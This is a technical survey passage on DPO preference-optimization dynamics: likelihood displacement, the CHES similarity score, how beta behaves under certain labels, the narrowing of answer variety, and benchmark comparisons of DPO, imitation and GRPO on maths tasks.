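If every response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step on one pair would always raise the chosen response. In a real model all responses depend on the same parameters, so a change that lowers the rejected response also affects the chosen one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out the size of this effect. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a very small DPO step changes them in proportion to

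$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2$$

The term $\|s_w\|^2$ measures how much the chosen response's own gradient raises its probability. The dot product $s_w \cdot s_l$ measures how much the rejected response reduces that increase, and it is large when the two gradients point the same way.

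Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.9. Their dot product is then 1.35. The chosen response changes by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 and the rejected one by 1.35 − 2.25 = −0.90. Both fall, and the margin grows by 0.55. Such a step can never shrink the margin on a single pair, because the change in margin is proportional to $\|s_w - s_l\|^2$.

The chosen response's probability can therefore fall when the two responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient. The balance between push and drag can also shift during a run. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked both in a model with half a billion parameters. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly at first, then declined as drag came to exceed push. The rejected response's log-probability fell throughout.

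### From "No" over "Never" to "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of likelihood displacement, the fall in a chosen response's probability during training. They call it benign if the probability shifts to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

Earlier explanations involved limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. After a round of SFT on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, for ten different prompts. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs.

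| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Main gainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

In the last row the probability went to other spellings of the same word, which is harmless, but in the first row the model learned to give the opposite answer. The pattern also appeared without the SFT round.

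The explanation is how the model's last layer scores tokens. The network represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of the two lists. When the answer is one token, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the score of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

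An invented example shows how training can make "Yes" more likely. Each token has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how plain it is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The direction of training is "No" minus "Never", or (−1, 2), which means less negative and plainer. A move of that size changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −5 and of "Yes" by +4. If the model began with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others, it ends with about 25% on "No" and 75% on "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 5, so the loss has fallen.

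### A similarity score for longer responses

Responses of many tokens have a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues show that the dot products between the embeddings of the two responses then matter as well. Their analysis treats the embeddings as freely adjustable, which is a simplification, and leads to a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, then

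$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as drag minus push in the gradient equation, with embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the probability of the chosen response will fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets and trained three models separately on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the higher a subset's scores were, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and on the lowest-scoring subset the chosen responses gained probability. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more to $H_w \cdot H_l$.

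### A model that learned to stop refusing

The same group then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both had the same label, a reward model was used to choose between them. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

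The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, which also lowered the probability of the preferred one, and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did similar harm.

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by filtering the training pairs. They adjusted the CHES score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

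The low-scoring pairs were mostly those with one refusal and one non-refusal. This is encouraging for correct–incorrect pairs, which by construction differ in the property being trained. It is also a reason to be wary of verifiers that reject correct answers over notation, because these errors produce pairs of two correct answers, which resemble the pairs of two refusals. The experiment used small models and a dataset with unusually many pairs of similar responses, so the size of the fall can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

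### Solutions that share most of their text

Correct and incorrect solutions to a maths problem often differ only slightly. Two solutions may agree for 300 tokens, then one multiplies correctly and the other doesn't, and both may close with the same sentence. Over the shared opening, the two log-probabilities are identical and cancel out of the margin, so DPO exerts no direct push there. The first differing token resembles the case of "No" against "Never". If the wording later matches again, DPO pushes the same words up in one solution and down in the other, even though the preceding text differs by only a few tokens and the hidden embeddings are likely to be close.

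Reinforcement learning has a related problem. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes two search runs that differ only at the end, where the correct one answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and the incorrect one answers "North Queensland". GRPO gives each run a single score, so it penalizes the whole incorrect run for the missing word, even though the text is nearly identical to the correct run. In another case, the incorrect run was long and improbable, and the correct one was short. The long run contributed many more negative updates.

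Shared wording does not reliably predict displacement, though. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with few edits between them cause it. But when Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by the number of edits, the ranking had almost no predictive value, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly every subset. Their datasets contain general instructions, where near copies are presumably rare, so the result may not apply to maths.

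The chosen response can also become less probable without accuracy falling. A model's accuracy on a problem is the total probability of all correct responses, and one written solution of several hundred tokens is a tiny part of that. If the lost probability moves to the same argument in different words, accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy falls if it moves to a wrong answer, and Jian and colleagues argue that it tends to move to the model's most likely output, which may be wrong. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and trained it on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out its most likely output. Training made the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, as intended, but it also made the omitted output more probable. This result comes from a single question, but it suggests including a model's most common mistakes among the rejected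 responses. A theorem by Pan and colleagues concerns the quality of the chosen responses, and is best discussed with the experiments that vary that quality.

### Losses altered to protect the correct answer

DPO-Positive, the remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response falls below its starting probability. With $g(y_w)$ for the chosen response's gain, the loss becomes

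$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda \max(0,\,-g(y_w))\,]\big)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to whole numbers from 5 to 500. With $\lambda$ at 5 and beta at 0.1, the pair whose responses lost 5 and 12 has an adjusted margin of 7 − 25 = −18, which raises its loss from 0.403 to about 1.95. The pair whose responses gained 2 and lost 5 has no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.403.

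*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this only partly solves the problem. When the chosen response's probability is above its starting value, the loss is identical to DPO's. The penalty becomes large only as that probability approaches zero, and the rejected responses still dominate the training.

The penalty can also overshoot. Write $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the weights that a loss puts on the two pushes. In DPO they are equal. From the equations of Chen, Wu and colleagues it follows that, when the gradients have a positive cosine $\rho$, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if

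$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

With the earlier numbers, the ratio has to lie between 1.35 and 1.67. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so the probabilities of both responses fall. DPO-Positive with $\lambda$ at 5 has a ratio of 6 while the penalty is active, so both probabilities rise until the chosen response's returns to its starting level. Chen, Wu and colleagues propose adjusting the two weights during training to keep the ratio in range. They report better results in several settings but don't claim that raising the probability of one response while lowering the other's is always best.

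Other recent proposals change different parts of the method:

- Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a response keeps its original probability. In effect each response gets its own beta, which doubles if its probability halves. On summaries of Reddit posts, their loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability, so what the rejected response loses should go to the chosen one. It traces displacement mainly to a few unlikely tokens.
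- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the troublesome pairs that Razin and colleagues would discard. They try small random changes to the parameters and check which ones raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one. They combine the verdicts into an update and report improvements on models from five families.

### Labels that are always certain

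When labels come from a verifier, theory predicts that beta, which is meant to keep the model near its reference copy, does so much less strongly than its role in the formula suggests.

Suppose that judges prefer one response to another with probability $p$. Averaged over many judgments, the DPO loss is lowest where the model's implied preference equals the judges', so $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, which gives

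$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of judgments for the chosen response | Best margin at beta 0.1 | Best margin at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 6.9 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

A higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference in every row except the last, where it makes no difference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins needs an infinitely higher reward than the response it beats. The best model then gives the losing response zero probability at any beta.

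They add that small samples can produce the same effect by accident. If people prefer a response 80% of the time and a dataset records three judgments, all three agree about half the time. Many datasets hold only one judgment per pair, so every label looks certain. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that in this case the models that minimise the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model. When a verifier labels the responses, the preference is actually certain, rather than appearing so because few judgments were collected.

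Reinforcement learning on the same labels behaves differently. A verifier that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one sets a reward gap of 1, so at beta 0.1 the ideal model multiplies the odds of right over wrong by a finite factor, $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. RLHF with a reward model also has some protection, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model never reaches the infinite gap that deterministic labels imply, and this underfitting keeps the penalty effective.

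Their remedy for pairs is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with $\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. At beta 0.1 the target margin is 5, and the loss penalizes a margin of 7. This restores a role for beta but does not stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. If its log-probability falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 10, the margin is still on target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO.

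### Variety among correct answers

A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, whether it uses algebra or a diagram. The ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Two correct answers get the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. If the reference model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong, the ideal solution still uses A three times as often as B.

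| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Ideal model, beta 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Ideal model, beta 0.1 | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% |

A remains three times as likely as B throughout. The objective rewards removing wrong answers, but not dropping a correct method. It also doesn't spread the answers more evenly across methods, so a method that the reference model almost never uses stays almost as rare relative to the others.

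Training on correct–incorrect pairs does not optimize for this solution, because each pair compares either A or B with a wrong answer, never A with B. If the labels were noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, both comparisons would have the same finite best margin, and the odds between A and B would stay fixed. When the labels are certain, no finite margin is best. Suppose beta is 0.1, and A has a margin of 60 over some wrong answer while B has a margin of 70 over the same one. The losses are 0.0025 and 0.0009, both close to zero, yet the odds of B against A have grown about 22,000-fold.

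The split therefore depends on which method appears more often among the chosen responses, how large its gradients are, and when training stops. On-policy data would favour the more common method, since a model that reaches three quarters of its correct answers by method A will also use A in about three quarters of its chosen responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another pressure, which it calls squeezing, in which probability concentrates on outputs the model is already confident of while both responses in the pair become less likely. The ideal solution doesn't require this kind of narrowing, which comes from training dynamics.

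### How a 60–40 preference becomes 98–2

Things change when judges compare two good answers with each other. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. The ideal solution divides this by beta, which at 0.1 gives 4.05. The odds of the first answer over the second are then

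$$e^{4.05} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

So the model gives the first answer about 98% of the time and the second about 2%. The split would be even only if the reference model had been 58 times as likely to give the second answer as the first.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, with two possible answers, the ideal model's probability for each is proportional to its reference probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer that answer. They say $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100.

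| Beta | Result of a 60–40 preference | Result of an 80–20 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| 0.5 | 69–31 | 94–6 |
| 0.1 | 98–2 | 99.9999–0.0001 |

The rule applies to wording as well as opinions. If readers only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the ideal model still uses that one nearly every time.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to problem solving. They imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. A model that tries coordinates 40% of the time has an over 99% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts. If it tries them 1.7% of the time (the more precise figure for the "2" above), the chance is about 16%. However, a method's share of the preferred solutions differs from its win rate against another method. If a verifier chose the solutions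 and both methods scored equally when correct, the earlier result applies and the ideal model keeps the reference odds. The 98–2 split requires judges who compare the two methods directly, or a quality score that slightly favours one of them.

Developers sometimes want sharpening. If the 40% who chose the second answer made mistakes, a model that follows the majority 98% of the time has corrected most of them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. The formula cannot distinguish a minority taste from an error because both enter it only as $p$.

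### Splitting the KL penalty

Beta controls two things at once. Slocum and colleagues separate them by writing the KL divergence as a difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the trained model's responses. It is high when the trained model produces responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The second term, the entropy, is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the same responses and measures how spread out they are. Standard training multiplies both terms by beta, so a developer who lowers beta to give the reward more weight also weakens the incentive for variety.

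Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps $\beta$ as the weight on the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$. In the ideal solution, an answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. Suppose the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ stays at 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the 60–40 preference becomes 88–12 instead of 98–2. With $\alpha$ at 1, it stays at 60–40.

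The method also brings the probabilities of equally rewarded answers closer together. Odds of 3 to 1 between two such answers in the reference model become $3^{\beta/\alpha}$, or about 1.7 to 1 with $\alpha$ at 0.2. The same flattening raises the probability of everything else that was unlikely under the reference model, including bad text, and the reward has to counteract that. Slocum and colleagues found that a middle setting worked best in their tests, which are discussed again with other attempts to keep answers varied.

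The version for preference pairs multiplies the trained model's log-probabilities by $\alpha$ and the reference model's by $\beta$. Its loss still depends only on a difference between the two responses, so when the labels are certain, training again increases that difference without limit, and the exact splits above no longer follow.

Hu and colleagues find a related limit in the standard losses. In a small simulation with three possible responses, they built preferences that implied shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. With beta close to zero, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the first response. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the mix of answers on some prompts without disturbing it on prompts where the reference model already had it right.

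### Assumptions that real training breaks

The ideal solutions assume a model that can assign any probability to any response, independently of the rest. Real networks share parameters across responses, which causes displacement. The formulas also assume enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response the model might write, but a typical dataset has only two responses per prompt. Training affects the other responses only indirectly.

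Training also stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. When the labels are certain, that minimum lies at an infinite margin, so stopping early does much to keep the model near its reference copy. Stopping early also lets beta keep some influence, because a higher beta makes the updates fade at a smaller margin. But Hu and colleagues prove that once training has any such limit, DPO and RLHF can have different best models, even with a perfect reward. In a simulation, the two matched when they could adjust the model freely and diverged as the researchers strengthened a penalty on its probabilities. Equivalence to RLHF therefore cannot alone explain DPO's good results in practice.

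The 98–2 prediction is more robust than it may seem, because it needs a margin of only 4.05, less than the 7 in the worked example, and an ordinary run could reach that. The outcome depends on whether the model learns a general preference or memorises single pairs. If one style wins 60% of comparisons across thousands of prompts, a model that cannot tell which prompts are the exceptions does best by learning the average, which leads to 98–2. A model that memorises each pair treats each label as certain and may favour a different style from one prompt to the next.

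## Experiments on tasks whose answers can be checked

Once a verifier has labelled a model's answers, a developer can train the model to imitate only the correct ones, train it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or run reinforcement learning. Imitation is simpler than training on pairs, and reinforcement learning, like training on pairs, uses incorrect answers. Training on pairs is therefore worthwhile only if it gives better results than imitation and nearly matches reinforcement learning.

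By 2024, several groups had run DPO in rounds, collecting new pairs from the updated model each time. Their models got better at following general instructions, but scores on reasoning tasks rose only a little or fell. Pang, Yuan and colleagues changed the loss and got much larger gains on reasoning tasks (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024).

### Four rounds on grade-school problems

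They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem.
2. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and sorted the solutions into a correct and an incorrect pool. The human-written solution also went into the correct pool, so that pool was never empty.
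3. The researchers went through both pools in parallel, starting a pool again when it ran out, until they had 10 pairs per problem. They dropped problems with no incorrect solution. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. They trained the model on these pairs, with its state at the start of the round as the reference model.

For the third and fourth rounds they made the sampling more random, hoping that the improved model would still make enough mistakes.

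The loss adds an imitation term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the correct solution, so the new term is the SFT loss per token. Pang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

The imitation term is weak at first but matters more as training proceeds. At the start of a round, DPO pushes the correct solution up and the incorrect one down with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For a solution of 200 tokens, the imitation term adds 1/200 = 0.005 to the upward push, making it 1.1 times the downward one. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the imitation term's stays the same. At a margin of 30, DPO's weight is about 0.0047, so the upward push is roughly twice the downward one. The term therefore does most to protect the correct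 solution late in training, when DPO alone would still push equally in both directions.

Pang and colleagues also tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems, running three rounds on each.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitation of correct samples | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
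| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with imitation term, first round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with imitation term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Plain DPO did worse than imitation on two of the three benchmarks. In the first round, training with the combined loss, which uses incorrect solutions as well as imitation, scored 7.9 points higher than imitation alone on GSM8K and 5.0 points higher on ARC-Challenge. The gain on MATH was only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

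Combining the two kinds of training in one loss worked better than running them one after the other. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate correct solutions and then ran plain DPO, it scored 60.3% on GSM8K. With the combined loss it scored 73.1%, with or without the imitation stage first.

Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so a guess is right about a quarter of the time. Some of the chosen responses must therefore have reached the right letter by chance after bad reasoning, yet the training still helped.

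### What the log-probability curves show

To understand the GSM8K results, Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions during training. Imitation training used only correct solutions, but it raised both log-probabilities and kept them close together. Plain DPO separated them but made the correct solutions less likely, especially if the model had already been through the imitation stage. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The margin grew with and without the imitation term, so the margin alone doesn't show whether correct solutions became more likely.

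The curves suggest that plain DPO did poorly because it lowered the probability of correct solutions, but the other two benchmarks make this less certain. Plain DPO barely changed the log-probabilities of correct solutions on either one, yet accuracy rose by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and did not rise on MATH. The probability of correct solutions is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy, as expected from the theory.

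The gains on GSM8K also shrank quickly, from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. The last gain amounts to about seven of the 1,319 test problems, too few to distinguish from chance. Every round used the same training problems, and the model had fewer mistakes to learn from each time. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third.

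Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with newly sampled pairs raised it to 78.0%.

Some of the improvement came from the model giving its usual answer more often. Before training, it scored 70.7% when the most common answer among 32 samples was graded, not far below its single-answer score after the first round. After four rounds, the same kind of vote scored 88.7%, so training also made the most common answer correct on more problems.

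### When imitation does as well

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on GSM8K using Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and the same code throughout. The imitation runs used the dataset's solutions, and the preference pairs came from the model's samples.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Imitation | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
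| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |

Imitation matched or beat DPO in models of up to 3 billion parameters but did much worse than DPO at 7 billion. Answer format explains much of this reversal, which Li attributes to model size. The 3B model scored 10.7% with a scorer that requires a particular format and 62.9% with one that also accepts other formats.

Format also affected the results at 7 billion parameters. The best model of that size used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and scored 85.8% under the strict scorer, 9.4 points above the imitation model. Under the lenient scorer, the SimPO model scored about 80.9% and the imitation model about 80.3%. The SimPO model had learned to present its answers correctly, which is useful, but it was hardly better at arithmetic.

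Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss on the 1.5B model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two highest averages were 53.9% for ORPO, which combines imitation with a comparison term, and 53.6% for DPO-Positive, against 49.8% for plain DPO. Both losses discourage the model from lowering the probability of the chosen response, as Pang and colleagues' term does. Five runs per loss were too few to confirm a gain of four points, so the result does not show that the choice of loss is unimportant.

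Training on more correct solutions can also improve accuracy about as much as training on pairs. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate 9,484 maths solutions, after which it averaged 68.9% on seven maths benchmarks. Adding a DPO stage with 70,352 pairs raised the average to 70.3%. Imitating 79,836 solutions, without the DPO stage, gave 70.7%.

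### Offline, semi-online and online training

Pang and colleagues trained in rounds and refreshed the pairs only a few times. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often pairs need refreshing. They trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on problems from the public NuminaMath collection, leaving out proofs and multiple-choice questions. They tested it on Math500 (500 problems from MATH), held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23 (problems from a 2023 school competition).

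| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On Math500, every method with refreshed responses beat offline DPO by 3.5 to 5.2 points. The differences among those methods are small compared with the standard errors, which are a little over 1 point on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. These errors come from sampling 50 answers to each test problem and do not include variation between training runs.

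Since there was no clear difference between refreshing the responses every step and every 100 steps, a developer can generate a large batch in parallel and train on it for a while. This is harder when each step must wait for new responses. DPO also saves memory because it needs only two responses per problem in each training step.

In these runs, pairing every correct response with every incorrect one worked about as well as drawing one pair at random, and so did adding the GRPO loss to this all-pairs version of DPO. The imitation term did not help in online or semi-online training either. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen responses' log-probabilities did not fall much in their runs, so the term had little to correct. This is consistent with the earlier GSM8K result, where plain DPO lowered those log-probabilities and the term helped.

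Online DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and the researchers had to change a setting of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, to make this less common. On maths, keeping the reference model fixed made responses more likely to become very short and less accurate.

### Mixing mathematics with conversation

Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison on everyday requests, using a reward model instead of the verifier. Refreshing the responses helped here too. DPO and GRPO again performed similarly, and which one scored higher depended on the benchmark and the judge.

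They also trained on both kinds of task with online DPO. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Conversation only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Conversation, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then conversation | 33.3 | 61.2 |
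| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on conversation alone lowered the maths score by 12 points. Training on maths first and then conversation left the maths score below where it started. Training on both together kept nearly all of the gain from maths training and gave a higher conversation score than training on conversation alone.

The researchers suggest that checked maths answers helped with conversation because Arena-Hard includes maths and coding requests. Longer training may also have contributed, since the mixed runs could last up to 15,000 steps, while the conversation-only run had 1,500 steps and 1,000 prompts. The harm to maths is harder to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who plans to train on checked answers first and judged preferences afterwards.

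### How close GRPO is to training on pairs

The similar results for online DPO and GRPO are less surprising once the two methods are written in the same form. Suppose a model writes $N$ answers to a problem and a fraction $p$ of them is correct. With scores of 1 and 0, subtracting the average gives each correct answer a weight of $1-p$ and each wrong one a weight of $-p$. The weighted sum of log-probabilities is then

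$$(1-p)\sum_{\text{correct}} \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; p\sum_{\text{wrong}} \log \pi_\theta(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where the sum on the right covers every correct–incorrect pair in the group. In the earlier example of one correct answer in four, the group has three pairs, and each contributes 0.25 upwards and 0.25 downwards, which gives the same weights as before.

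Unlike this simple version, standard GRPO also divides the scores by their spread and clips large changes in probability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives a similar form for the full loss, in which each problem is weighted in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.22 for one it solves 95% of the time.

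GRPO still differs from DPO in that it gives every correct answer in a group the same weight, however likely the answer has already become, whereas DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. The same paper points out that GRPO compares clipped probability ratios rather than the probabilities of whole responses, so a training step does not necessarily make correct answers more likely than incorrect ones.

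In 2025, Wu and colleagues made the resemblance closer by reducing the group to two answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version matched or beat GRPO with 16 answers on most reasoning benchmarks. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) object that the argument for the resemblance is too broad, because it covers any method that makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Since the argument cannot show which loss trains a better model, they compared the losses directly.

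### DPO and GRPO on newer models

Zhang and Stratos consider Lanchantin and colleagues' evidence inconclusive because every method scored below 60% on Math500. They attribute the low scores to the training data, but the starting model is a more likely cause. Lanchantin and colleagues' model scored 47.4% before training, whereas Zhang and Stratos's model, Qwen3-4B, scored 84.5%.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, with semi-online DPO, and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips problems where all answers have the same score and penalizes overlong answers. Their own method, ReNCE, compares each correct answer with all the incorrect ones at once. Two of the six benchmarks come from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year for strong high-school students.

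| Training | Average of six | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 32.5% | 19.2% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 60.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 67.4% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 49.2% | 35.8% | 71.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.8% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 69.4% |
| ReNCE | 63.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 70.3% |

Zhang and Stratos conclude that GRPO and DAPO significantly outperform DPO. GRPO's lead comes entirely from AIME, where it solved about seven more of the 60 problems than DPO on average. DPO was ahead on each of the other four benchmarks. The conclusion is better supported for DAPO, which did better than DPO on four benchmarks, including both years of AIME, and was level or almost level on the other two. GRPO was also trained for 200 rounds of sampling, compared with 80 for DAPO and DPO.

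In Li's experiments, the 1.5B model scored 58.0% on GSM8K after training with GRPO and 49.1% after training with DPO. But GRPO used answers generated during training, while DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so the gap could be due to when the data was generated as much as to the loss. The 0.5B model did slightly worse with GRPO than with DPO, and Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models.

Developers can also use both methods in sequence. Li, Zhou and colleagues inserted a DPO stage between imitation and GRPO. The final maths average hardly changed for Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters (67.3% with the stage and 67.2% without) and 8 billion (58.5% and 58.4%). For the model with 4 billion, adding the stage lowered the average from 54.2% to 50.5%. The larger models apparently learned nothing from the pairs that they would not have learned from GRPO alone.

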